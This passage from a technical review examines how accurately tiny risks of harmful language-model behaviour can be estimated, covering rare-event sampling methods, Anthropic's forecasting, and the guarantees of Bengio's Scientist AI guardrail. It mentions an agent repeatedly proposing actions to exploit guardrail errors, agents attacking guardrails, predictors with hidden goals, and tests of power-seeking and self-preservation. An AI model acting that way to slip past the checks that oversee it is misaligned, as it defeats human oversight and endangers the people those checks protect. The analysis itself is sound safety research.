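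Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. The request with the estimate of 5e-12 had a rephrasing with an estimate of 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rephrasings with the highest estimates produce harmful responses fairly often. An operator therefore can't assume that an estimate for one wording applies to another.

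Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could determine accurately. In most of their tests, the event was that a particular token appears somewhere in a response of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Measuring a probability of 1e-9 to within 10% by counting would take about 10^11 responses. Instead, for each sampled response *y* and target token *v*, they computed

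Σ *p*(*v* | *y*₁, …, *y*_(ℓ−1)),

where the sum runs over the positions ℓ that no earlier *v* precedes. Each term is the model's probability that *v* comes next. Because *v* can appear for the first time at only one position, the average of this sum over many responses is exactly the probability that *v* appears at all.

Every response contributes a positive amount to this average, even if it does not contain the target. With about a million responses, the relative standard error was 0.74% for a probability of 4.0e-9 in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and 1.3% for a probability of 1.1e-9 in Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion. These are much better reference values than Wu and Hilton's, but the method requires knowing exactly which token completes the event, so it would not work for an event such as "the response helps someone to commit fraud".

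Yang and colleagues tested a method called Iterative Unalignment against these values. It also samples from an altered copy of the model. The copy has to produce the event often, and produce the different versions of the event in roughly the same proportions as the original model does. Otherwise the estimate will usually be too low, as when an importance sampler misses a route to a catastrophe. Yang and colleagues warn that one can't rule out this problem by checking the weights of the sampled responses.

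### Quantile log error

Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by repeating each estimate many times and taking the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(estimate/true probability)|.

A quantile log error of 1 means that at least 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, and 0.30 means that they are within a factor of two. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

They prefer this to the average squared relative error, because an underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum being averaged, while an estimate ten times too high adds 81. In one of their tests, the estimates were worst for an event with a probability of about 1e-10, and were mostly far too low. Yet when measured by squared relative error, the estimates for that event showed the greatest improvement over ordinary sampling.

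The table shows how many samples it took to reach a quantile log error of 1. Each of the first three rows is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples from the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, GPT-2 Small, 10-token responses | 1e-8 to 1e-7 | 87 million | 349 |
| One token, GPT-2 Small, 50-token responses | 1e-8 to 1e-7 | 92 million | 1,103 |
| One token, Gemma-2, 10-token responses | 1e-8 to 1e-7 | 135 million | 1,445 |
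| "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, GPT-2 Small | 1.25e-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7e-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 |

The last column excludes preparing the altered copy, which takes 38,400 responses for a single-token event. With that preparation included, the method cut computing time by a factor of about 1,750 for the first row, 35 for the three words in order and 11 for the same words in any order. The three-word events are closer to the refusal threshold of one in a million, and their smaller savings suggest that the advantage shrinks as events become more complicated. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, the method required far more computation than ordinary sampling.

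With only 128 samples from the prepared copy, the average quantile log error for events between 1e-9 and 1e-7 was 1.17, or a factor of about 15. The advantage over ordinary sampling shrank as Yang and colleagues required more accuracy. Their averaged comparisons stop at an error of 0.5, or a factor of 3.2, because checking stricter targets would have required too many ordinary samples.

### Estimates of zero

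A method can also fail by returning zero while passing its internal checks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through responses. At each step, a program cuts the current response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours extreme values of some score, and a final reweighting corrects for this bias.

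Dorman and colleagues tried the method on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They studied how often its stories are unusually hard to read and how often the model assigns them unusually high or low probability. For comparison, they generated 4.2 million ordinary stories. A one-in-a-million event would appear only about four times in that many stories, so they can't confirm estimates much below that probability.

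Yang and colleagues ran this method on five of their single-token events. They gave it 38% more computing time than they allowed for one 128-sample estimate with their own method, including preparation.

| True probability | Random walk | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2e-4 | 6.0e-4 | 6.2e-4 |
| 1.1e-5 | 7.4e-6 | 7.5e-6 |
| 1.8e-6 | 0 | 2.4e-6 |
| 1.2e-7 | 0 | 9.4e-8 |
| 1.4e-8 | 0 | 1.3e-8 |

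For the three rarest events, the random walk never reached a response that contained the target. Yang and colleagues point out that such a walk can miss the event and still pass the standard test. The test checks whether several walks have settled on the same distribution, so they can pass if they all miss the event. The developers of the competing method ran the comparison between the two methods and did not tune the random walk for each event, so better settings might have found some of the missing responses.

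All five estimates in the final column are within a factor of two of the true probabilities. That is encouraging, but one estimate for each of five events doesn't show how often the method would be that accurate.

Operators should not treat an estimate of zero from an importance sampler or a random walk like one from ordinary sampling. If an event never occurs in three million ordinary samples, the rule of three limits its probability to about one in a million. Not seeing the event in samples from an altered model gives no such limit, unless the operator has other reasons to believe the altered model covers the event.

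### From a small test to a whole deployment

Developers also need to know how likely a harmful response is on the worst of many future queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) extrapolates this from a small test. It estimates the probability of a harmful response to each test query, then examines how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

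The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. For many distributions, the far tail has one of a few simple shapes, so the highest observations are enough to fit a curve that continues beyond the data. Anthropic found that the logarithm of the highest risk follows a power law. If *n* is the number of queries and *p*_max the highest risk among them, this means roughly that

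−ln(*p*_max) = *c* × *n*^(−*b*),

where *c* and *b* are constants fitted to the test results.

For example, suppose the highest risk is 1e-6 among 100 queries and 1e-4 among 1,000. Then −ln(*p*_max) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest risk will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 6.5% among a million. The forecast risk can therefore be high even when no query in the test had a risk above one in 10,000.

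Anthropic checked its forecasts against measurements on larger sets of queries. For dangerous information, such as instructions for making harmful chemicals, it extrapolated by factors of up to about a hundred, for instance from 900 queries to 90,000, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. For multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power or try to preserve itself, the average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. Because this error is additive, it gives almost no information about accuracy for probabilities near one in a million.

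The forecast also depends on the risk estimates for the test queries. Angell and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers used the probability of one fixed harmful response as a proxy to avoid repeated sampling. If many other responses are also harmful, the proxy is lower than the total probability of harm.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their own estimates. If a fraction *F* of queries have a risk of at most *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent queries has a higher risk is 1 − *F*^*n*. They estimated *F* from 30% of their 7,725 rephrased requests and predicted the highest risk in the other 70% well. But they split the rephrasings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same 309 requests. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would probably be harder.

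The forecast in both studies concerns the worst of many queries from a known population. It doesn't identify which query will be dangerous, as a guardrail must. It would also no longer apply if attackers, or an agent looking for weaknesses, sent a different mix of queries.

### A factor of ten or a factor of two

| Study | Lowest probability with a reliable reference | Accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|
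| Wu and Hilton | About 1e-8, with noisier values down to 1e-9 | Typically a factor of 4 to 6, after adjustment to the known truth |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same benchmark | Typical errors from about fourfold to more than a thousandfold |
| Anthropic | Not directly comparable | Within a factor of ten in 86% of forecasts |
| Angell and colleagues | About 1e-3, with noisier values down to 1e-4 | Close to ordinary sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
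| Dorman and colleagues | About 1e-6 | Failed below 1e-5 in Yang and colleagues' test |
| Yang and colleagues | 1e-9 | Within a factor of ten in 95% of repeated estimates, given enough samples |

Estimates accurate to within a factor of ten would be just good enough to prevent the mistake in the running example. To block every action with a true risk of one in a million or more, the designers would have to refuse at an estimated risk of 1e-7 instead, and accept more needless refusals. But a quantile log error of 1 allows one estimate in twenty to be off by more than a factor of ten, and an agent that keeps proposing actions will eventually benefit from those errors.

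The best results also come from easy events in small models. Yang and colleagues explain that the sampling needed to measure the spread of estimates across hundreds of events limited the size of the models they could study. To use any of these methods except Anthropic's forecast, an evaluator must know which tokens count as the event or have a program that recognises it. The most accurate methods also require access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack.

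### Output probability and harm probability

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model produces some output is not an estimate of how often its actions cause harm. The overall probability of harm is

Σ *P*(output) × *P*(harm | output),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The methods in these studies estimate the first factor, or the total probability of a set of outputs. They assume that someone else has already determined which outputs are harmful.

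Suppose an agent produces an openly destructive plan with probability 1e-7, and developers estimate that probability exactly. If the agent also produces, in one run out of ten, an ordinary-looking plan with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1e-5, a hundred times the estimate.

ARC proposes connecting the two with a catastrophe detector, a program that determines whether a proposed action would cause large-scale harm. Wu and Hilton suggest that another language model could similarly check for simpler properties, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug. Angell and colleagues used a trained judge this way and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades them.

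At these probabilities, the judge's mistakes can easily matter more than sampling error. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, the estimated probability of harm will be about 1e-4 even if the true probability is far lower. Wu and Hilton therefore think that a catastrophe detector would need a definition so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident. But a strict detector may miss some kinds of harm entirely, and drawing more samples won't correct that.

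A guardrail only has to estimate the second factor, the chance of harm given an action, because the agent has already proposed the action. Rare-output methods could help if the guardrail's predictor randomly generates possible consequences of that action. A catastrophe would then be a rare output of the predictor, and importance sampling or splitting could estimate how often the predictor generates one, although the resulting estimate of harm would be only as accurate as the predictor.

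## What does the safety argument for Scientist AI guarantee at such thresholds?

The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that its developers would train to approximate a Bayesian posterior. An exact posterior starts with a prior probability for each theory of how the world works, raises or lowers it according to how well the theory explains the data, and answers each question with the weighted average of the theories' predictions. An exact posterior can underestimate a risk only by a limited factor. But the accuracy results for the trained predictor limit its additive error, and they don't include an estimate of the computation needed to make that error small enough for a threshold of one in a million.

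### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail could bound the true risk of an action without knowing which theory is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data, one of which is correct. A majority vote may overrule the correct member. Acting on the highest harm estimate avoids this, but it lets any member block an action, however implausible their theory. The guardrail therefore has to balance caution against the plausibility of each theory.

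The simplest version of the argument assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. For each action, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and uses that theory's harm estimate. With enough data, the true theory almost surely ends up with the highest weight. If the guardrail picks the true theory, its estimate equals the true risk. If it picks another theory despite its lower weight, that theory must predict more harm than the true one, so the estimate is above the true risk. The result doesn't specify how much data this takes.

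An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so the second version drops the independence assumption. The true theory may then never have the largest posterior weight. But if its prior weight is *w*₀, then with probability at least 1 − *γ* its posterior weight never falls below *γw*₀. The proof uses the reciprocal of the posterior weight, which does not rise on average if the theory is true. A positive quantity of this kind has a chance of at most *γ* of ever reaching 1/*γ* times its starting value.

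The guardrail now ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction *s* of the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked theories, then acts on the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. If *s* is below *γw*₀, then with probability at least 1 − *γ*, this predicted risk is at least the true risk for every action at every time. The result requires an exact posterior and a true theory with some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to collect informative data about harm.

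They tested these guardrails in a small simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options, each with ten known yes/no features. A hidden list determined which features added to the average reward, and any reward above a limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. There were only 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so the program could compute the posterior exactly.

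A guardrail that used the average risk over all the lists prevented every explosion at low refusal thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. The performance of the guardrail that used the kept theories depended strongly on *s*. It rejected almost every action when *s* was near zero. When *s* was near one, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values of *s*, it performed about as well as the guardrail that used the average.

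The theorem guarantees 95% confidence in this simulation only if *s* is below 0.05/1,024, or 4.9e-5, and it guarantees nothing if *s* is above about 0.001. The guardrail's estimates were at least the true risk far more often than the theorem requires, but for large *s* the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The simulation does not test probabilities near one in a million. Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes of at most 25 actions. If every action had carried a one in a million risk, the expected number of explosions would have been at most 0.25.

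### What an exact posterior guarantees

The average risk under an exact posterior already limits the true risk. Let *w* be the posterior weight of the true theory, *p* the risk under that theory and *q* the average over all theories. The true theory contributes *wp* to the average, and no other theory can contribute a negative amount, so *q* is at least *wp*. Therefore

*p* ≤ *q*/*w*.

In the running example, the true risk is a hundred times the estimate, so an exact posterior could produce this error only if the true theory had a weight of 1% or less. Suppose a hundred theories fit the data equally well, and the action has a risk of 1e-5 under the true theory and no risk under the others. The average risk is then exactly 1e-7.

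This is a relative guarantee, equivalent to a max-divergence of at most ln(1/*w*) between the true theory and the posterior average. It holds for each action separately, so an agent that searches through a billion plans can't find one whose risk the posterior underestimates by more than a factor of 1/*w*. If designers knew that *w* was at least one half, they could refuse every action with an estimated risk of 5e-7 or more and never release one with a true risk of one in a million or more.

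They can't determine *w* from the posterior, though, because they don't know which theory is true. The general result guarantees only that *w* ≥ *γw*₀. In the simulation, this means that, with 95% confidence, the risk is underestimated by a factor of at most 20,480. To enforce a threshold of one in a million, the guardrail would have to refuse at an average risk of 4.9e-11. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior weight of about 8e-31, so the factor is 2.5e31 and the guarantee is useless in practice.

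Data usually raise the true theory's weight far above this floor. But they can't distinguish theories that agree about everything observed so far and differ only about an untried action.

### Adding an approximation error

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over realistic theories, and even approximating one can be intractable. Suppose a neural network's estimate *q* is within *δ* of the exact posterior average. The average could then be as high as *q* + *δ*, and the bound becomes

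*p* ≤ (*q* + *δ*)/*w*.

The table shows the effect on an estimate of 1e-7 when the true theory has a weight of one half.

| Additive error *δ* | Largest possible true risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0e-7 |
| 1e-7 | 4.0e-7 |
| 1e-6 | 2.2e-6 |
| 1e-4 | 2.0e-4 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% |

An additive error of one in a million is enough to void the guarantee at the refusal threshold. With an error of 0.01, the bound would be about 2% even if the estimate were zero.

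Even if the posterior put all its weight on the true theory, an additive error of less than 0.00001 in the network's estimate could still produce the mistake in the running example.

Bengio and colleagues list imperfect estimation as an open problem and ask how to correct for it conservatively. They expect the set of kept theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone, so using that set instead of the average doesn't avoid the problem.

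### Epistemic caution

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes how developers might train such a network. They would first convert the training text into true-or-false statements that separate "someone claimed this" from "this is true". The predictor learns to estimate the probability of one statement given others. Its training loss must have a single minimum, at the exact posterior, and developers must never select a predictor for the real-world effects of its answers. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest unobserved facts that bear on a question, and the predictor averages its answer over a small sample of them.

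That average can miss a rare but important explanation. Suppose the posterior gives 99% of its weight to explanations under which an action's risk is 1e-7 and 1% to one under which it is 1e-3. The correct average is about 1e-5. If the system samples 50 explanations in proportion to their weight, there is about a 60% chance that it never draws the dangerous one and estimates the risk as 1e-7.

The paper's accuracy results assume that, as training continues, the share of deployment queries on which the estimate differs from the posterior by more than *δ* shrinks to zero, as does *δ* itself. From this assumption, Bengio and colleagues prove a property they call epistemic caution, which concerns predictions that are more confident than the posterior.

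At level *ρ*, the predictor fails on a query if its estimate is below *ρ*/2 while the posterior is above *ρ*, or if it makes the mirror-image mistake near 1. It is cautious at that level if the share of queries on which it fails shrinks to zero with more training. Near zero, a failure is always an underestimate by more than a factor of two. So if the guardrail refuses every action with an estimated risk of 5e-7 or more, it releases an action with a posterior risk above 1e-6 only when the predictor fails at *ρ* = 1e-6. In the running example, if the posterior equals the true risk, the predictor fails at every level between 2e-7 and 1e-5.

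The proof uses the fact that the estimate and the posterior differ by more than *ρ*/2 on any query where the predictor fails. The assumption implies that such queries become rare once *δ* is below *ρ*/2. For a threshold of one in a million, *δ* must fall below 5e-7. The paper gives no rate for this decrease and leaves the link between compute and approximation error to future work.

A predictor can be cautious at ordinary thresholds and still fail at one in a million. Suppose every action has a posterior risk between 1e-5 and 0.01, and the predictor answers 1e-7 each time. Its additive error never exceeds 0.01, and it never fails at any threshold of 0.01 or more, but it fails on every action at one in a million. Bengio argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that we can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. For this guardrail, high confidence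 has to mean more than 99.9999% confidence that an action won't cause a catastrophe.

The share of failures must also be tiny. If the predictor fails on a fraction *κ* of queries, the average posterior risk from released actions can be as high as *ρ* + *κ*, because the posterior risk on a failed query could be as high as 1. If *κ* is one in a thousand, the bound is about 0.1% per query. The definition also assumes that the distribution of queries is fixed, but an agent looking for the predictor's mistakes would change it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries.

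### Asking about the threshold directly

The paper also suggests another kind of query that seems to avoid the need for relative accuracy. The guardrail could query the probability that the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below one in a million" is true, instead of the probability of harm itself. The statement is a mathematical claim about the prior and the data, so it is either true or false, and the ideal answer is 1 or 0. An estimate with an additive error below one half would still fall on the correct side of one half.

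This makes the difficulty computational. To check the claim, a program must compute the posterior precisely enough to compare it with one in a million, which may be intractable in general. Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor with limited computation will be uncertain about such statements.

Even a small chance that the predictor is wrong about an action's risk can push the average risk above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1e-6, and the guardrail releases actions when the predictor is 99% sure that their posterior risk is below it. Suppose also that the predictor is right about 99% of the released actions. If the other 1% have an average risk of 1e-3, they add 1e-5 to the average risk per released action, which is ten times the threshold. Reducing this added risk requires either much greater confidence or a separate limit on how dangerous the exceptions can be.

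### A guardrail in log-odds

The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the estimated probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the estimated probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail subtracts the log-odds of the second from the log-odds of the first, counts a negative result as zero, and withholds the answer if the result is at least *α*. When both probabilities are small, the difference is nearly the logarithm of their ratio, so the guardrail depends on the relative accuracy of the estimates.

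To avoid infinite log-odds, Bengio and colleagues clip every probability to the range from *ε* to 1 − *ε*, for some fixed *ε* below one half. If the risk of withholding is below *ε*, the guardrail refuses when the estimated risk of release reaches about *ε* × *e*^*α*. With *ε* = 1e-7 and *α* = ln(10) ≈ 2.3, this threshold is one in a million. In the running example, the release actually raises the log-odds by 4.6, but the estimated increase is zero.

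Clipping also hides every difference below *ε*. With *ε* = 1e-4, a risk of 1e-5 and a risk of 1e-9 both count as 1e-4, and the guardrail releases both actions however small *α* is. The paper's definition of a dangerous predictor uses the same clipping, so if a whole deployment raised the posterior risk of catastrophe from 1e-9 to 1e-5, the measured increase would be zero. The paper doesn't set a value for *ε*, but for this threshold *ε* would have to be below one in a million. The predictor must also store its answers precisely enough, because with 16 binary digits after the point, the smallest positive probability is 1.5e-5.

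How much added risk *α* allows depends on the background risk. If the probability of harm is 0.1% when the system withholds its answer, an *α* of 2.3 allows a release that raises it to almost 1%. To block every release that adds one in a million or more to that 0.1%, *α* would have to be about 0.001.

### From additive error to log-odds

An additive error can become a large error in log-odds. When a probability *p* changes slightly, its log-odds change by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much. Within the clipped range, this multiplier is largest at *ε*, where it is about 1/*ε*, so an additive error of *δ* can change one log-odds estimate by up to about *δ*/*ε*. Reliably detecting an increase of *α* in log-odds requires *δ* to be far below *εα*.

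The guardrail uses two estimates, and the worst case is an underestimate of the release risk together with an overestimate of the background. For tiny probabilities, the largest increase this can hide is

ln(1 + 2*δ*/*ε*),

which is about 2*δ*/*ε* when *δ* is much smaller than *ε*. The table uses *ε* = 1e-7.

| Additive error in each estimate | Largest hidden increase in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 1e-9 | 0.02 |
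| 1e-8 | 0.18 |
| 1e-7 | 1.1 |
| 1e-6 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 12.2 |

Suppose the designers want to catch every true increase of 2.3 and leave a margin by refusing at an estimated increase of 1.15. The additive error must then be at most about 1.6e-7.

The background estimate matters as much as the estimate for the release. If the true background is 1e-7 and the guardrail estimates 6e-7, an *α* of 2.3 allows an action with a correctly estimated risk of 5.9e-6, almost six times the intended threshold. But if the predictor underestimates both risks by the same factor and both estimates stay above *ε*, the errors cancel and the difference in log-odds is unaffected.

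Long deployments require still more accuracy. Releases that are acceptable individually could together exceed the system's limit on the total increase in log-odds, so Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing that limit among them. If a million releases share a limit of ln(2), enough to double the odds of harm, and their effects add up, each release gets an *α* of 6.9e-7. With *ε* at 1e-7, the additive error must then be below 3.5e-14.

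### Eventual accuracy on each query

Additive convergence eventually gives relative accuracy on any single query whose posterior probability is strictly between zero and one. If the posterior is 1e-5, the estimate is within a factor of two once its additive error stays below 5e-6. As the error shrinks to zero, the ratio of the estimate to the posterior approaches one and the log-odds converge. If the posterior is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, but the clipped log-odds still converge.

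The paper's other accuracy result uses convergence of this kind, on each query separately. An appendix derives a safety result from it. With enough computation, the guardrail's decisions approach those of a guardrail with the exact posterior. If that ideal system would keep the total risk of a deployment within the limit, which the paper assumes, the trained system eventually does too. (Any query exactly at the guardrail's threshold would need separate treatment, because a tiny error in either direction changes the decision.)

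The predictor may need far more training to be accurate on some queries than on others. The paper limits the length of queries, so a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many, and with enough training the predictor would be accurate on all of them. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens. An operator can't tell from this result whether a predictor trained with a given amount of compute has reached one-in-a-million accuracy on the current query.

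### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem in the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm, under the exact posterior, above the limit. The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialization, and suppose training multiplies the fraction in each band by at most *C*. Then, at any step, the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is at most *CR*.

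The proof just adds up the bands, so the guarantee depends on *C* and *R* being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, and that *R* should be small because serious harm would require many underestimates that fit together. To illustrate, they describe a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. If 1% of predictors make the required mistake on any one turn, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

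The case is very different when a single wrong release is enough to cause the harm. If 1% of the predictors in some band would make that mistake, *R* could be as high as 1%. The paper explicitly excludes uncoordinated, honest mistakes due to limited data or compute. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, also says that the argument does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. The hundredfold underestimate in the running example can be such a mistake, so it does not contradict the theorem.

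A predictor could also make thousands of dangerous underestimates that fit together without having any goal, if its smallest probabilities were all a hundred times too low. Because these errors would share one cause, multiplying 1% by itself 10,000 times would not show how common such predictors are. The paper's appendix acknowledges that its sparsity argument can fail if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which the loss barely changes. Underestimating tiny risks is such a direction under log loss, since a hundredfold underestimate of a 1e-5 risk adds only 3.6e-5 nats to the expected loss.

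The appendix also finds reason for optimism in the fact that a network that starts with log-odds near zero estimates most probabilities at about 50%, which is far from underestimating a catastrophe. This starting point does little by itself to ensure that training stops in the right place, because training must lower the log-odds a long way to predict rare events correctly. For a risk of 1e-5, the correct log-odds are −11.5. If training lowers them to −16.1, the estimate is 1e-7.

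The claims about *C* and *R* are partly testable. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. Neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice.

### Proposed safeguards

The design includes several measures against ordinary errors. One sets a minimum share of the training weight for questions about harm. If one in a million ordinary queries is such a question and developers give these questions 10% of the weight, errors on them count 100,000 times as much in the average loss. Errors on a few questions could still be large. The paper also allows any loss whose only minimum is the exact posterior, so developers could choose one that puts more weight on tiny probabilities.

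For the errors that remain, Bengio and colleagues propose conservative margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. They answer the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that approximation errors would show up as higher loss or greater uncertainty. At a threshold of one in a million, the rise in loss could be far too small for developers to notice. The predictor would then have to express its uncertainty reliably, but the paper lists an explicit error estimator as future engineering work.

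In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a similar idea, in which the system gives a confidence interval for each probability and rejects questions it can't answer reliably. This could prevent the mistake in the running example. If the predictor reported a range from 1e-9 to 1e-5 instead of a single estimate of 1e-7, a guardrail that used the upper end would refuse. But the interval would need to be accurate in relative terms, even on the queries where the main estimate is worst. With an interval of plus or minus 0.01, the guardrail would refuse every time. Bengio said that the formal guarantees don't depend on the uncertainty estimator. That is true of the theorem about dangerous predictors, but protection against honest mistakes may depend on it heavily.

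The guarantees may also not apply to the first working versions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training from scratch and that fine-tuning an existing model would lose them, although he thought fine-tuning was worth trying. He expected an early system to be useful as a guardrail even if it did not meet all the mathematical conditions.

Published criticism has mostly concerned the broader plan. The online essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for both practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kind of alignment failures as an agent. It also objects to the idea that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly addresses this objection, because its predictor has to forecast what would happen if the system released a given answer. This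 makes the question put to the guardrail well defined, but doesn't make the numerical estimate more accurate.

Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that no guardrail will ever be perfect and that a completely adversarial case, in which an agent attacks the guardrail, is "hopeless". He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, so that training never pushes the agent towards actions on which the guardrail is unreliable. The agent would then select fewer actions whose risks are underestimated, provided that the network can detect where its estimates are unreliable. The 2026 paper does not cover agents that attack the guardrail, and it leaves adversarial queries to future work.

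## What if the model behind the estimate is wrong?

Every estimate of a tiny risk depends on some theory, model or calculation, and the chance that one of these is wrong may be far larger than the risk itself. A Bayesian predictor has the same weakness, since its guarantee holds only if its prior gives the true theory some weight.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the problem for scientific reports on catastrophes. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the report's argument is sound. The report's figure is *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. But the probability that matters for a decision is

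*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the reader's estimate of the risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

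The difference between the overall probability and the report's figure is

*P*(not *A*) × (*P*(*X* | not *A*) − *P*(*X* | *A*)).

When the report's figure is small, the possibility that its model is wrong creates an almost constant additive error. Given the reader's doubts, this error is about one in a million whether the report's figure is 1e-5, 1e-9 or zero. It hardly matters for an estimate of 1e-5, but it multiplies an estimate of 1e-9 by a thousand. The running example can arise this way too. If a guardrail estimates a risk of 1e-7, but there is a 1% chance that its model is flawed and a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about 1e-5.

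Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could just as easily make the true risk lower than the estimate. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and too low by almost any amount.

They also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. The estimate in the example would then be 0.9 × 1e-9 + 0.1 × 1e-6, or about 1e-7, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

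### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model derived from it, and correct calculations. They give examples of failures in each.

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
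- **Calculation.** A standard search program in the Java language contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it. The bug appeared only when the program searched very large lists.

To estimate the overall error rate, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

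These figures make a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw plausible, but they don't measure how often risk assessments are flawed. Most rounding errors don't affect a paper's conclusion, but journals retract only papers with serious flaws that somebody has noticed. Ord and colleagues add that error rates may be lower in the hard sciences than in applied ones.

### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York, some people feared that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the probability below 2e-9 per year of operation. It relied on cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars.

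The analysis takes about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. That chance is more than a million times the estimated risk.

The safety case did have a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. After correcting for this, they concluded that the annual risk was below 1e-12. The one flaw found supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss flaws. But correcting it did not reveal a greater danger, which suggests that the risk may remain tiny when an argument fails.

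The risk if the safety argument is flawed is the hardest number to estimate, and the conclusion about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) depends on it. Ord and colleagues count the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the chance of disaster must be below 1.5e-7. Even if the safety argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They call it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A physicist could argue that nearly all possible flaws would leave the collider harmless, but someone would have to assess how reliable that argument is too.

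A second independent argument can reduce the risk from flaws. The LHC's safety analysis for black holes has three layers:

1. Several theories predict that such black holes would decay almost at once.
2. If they did not decay, cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones, unless black holes can quickly lose their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely.
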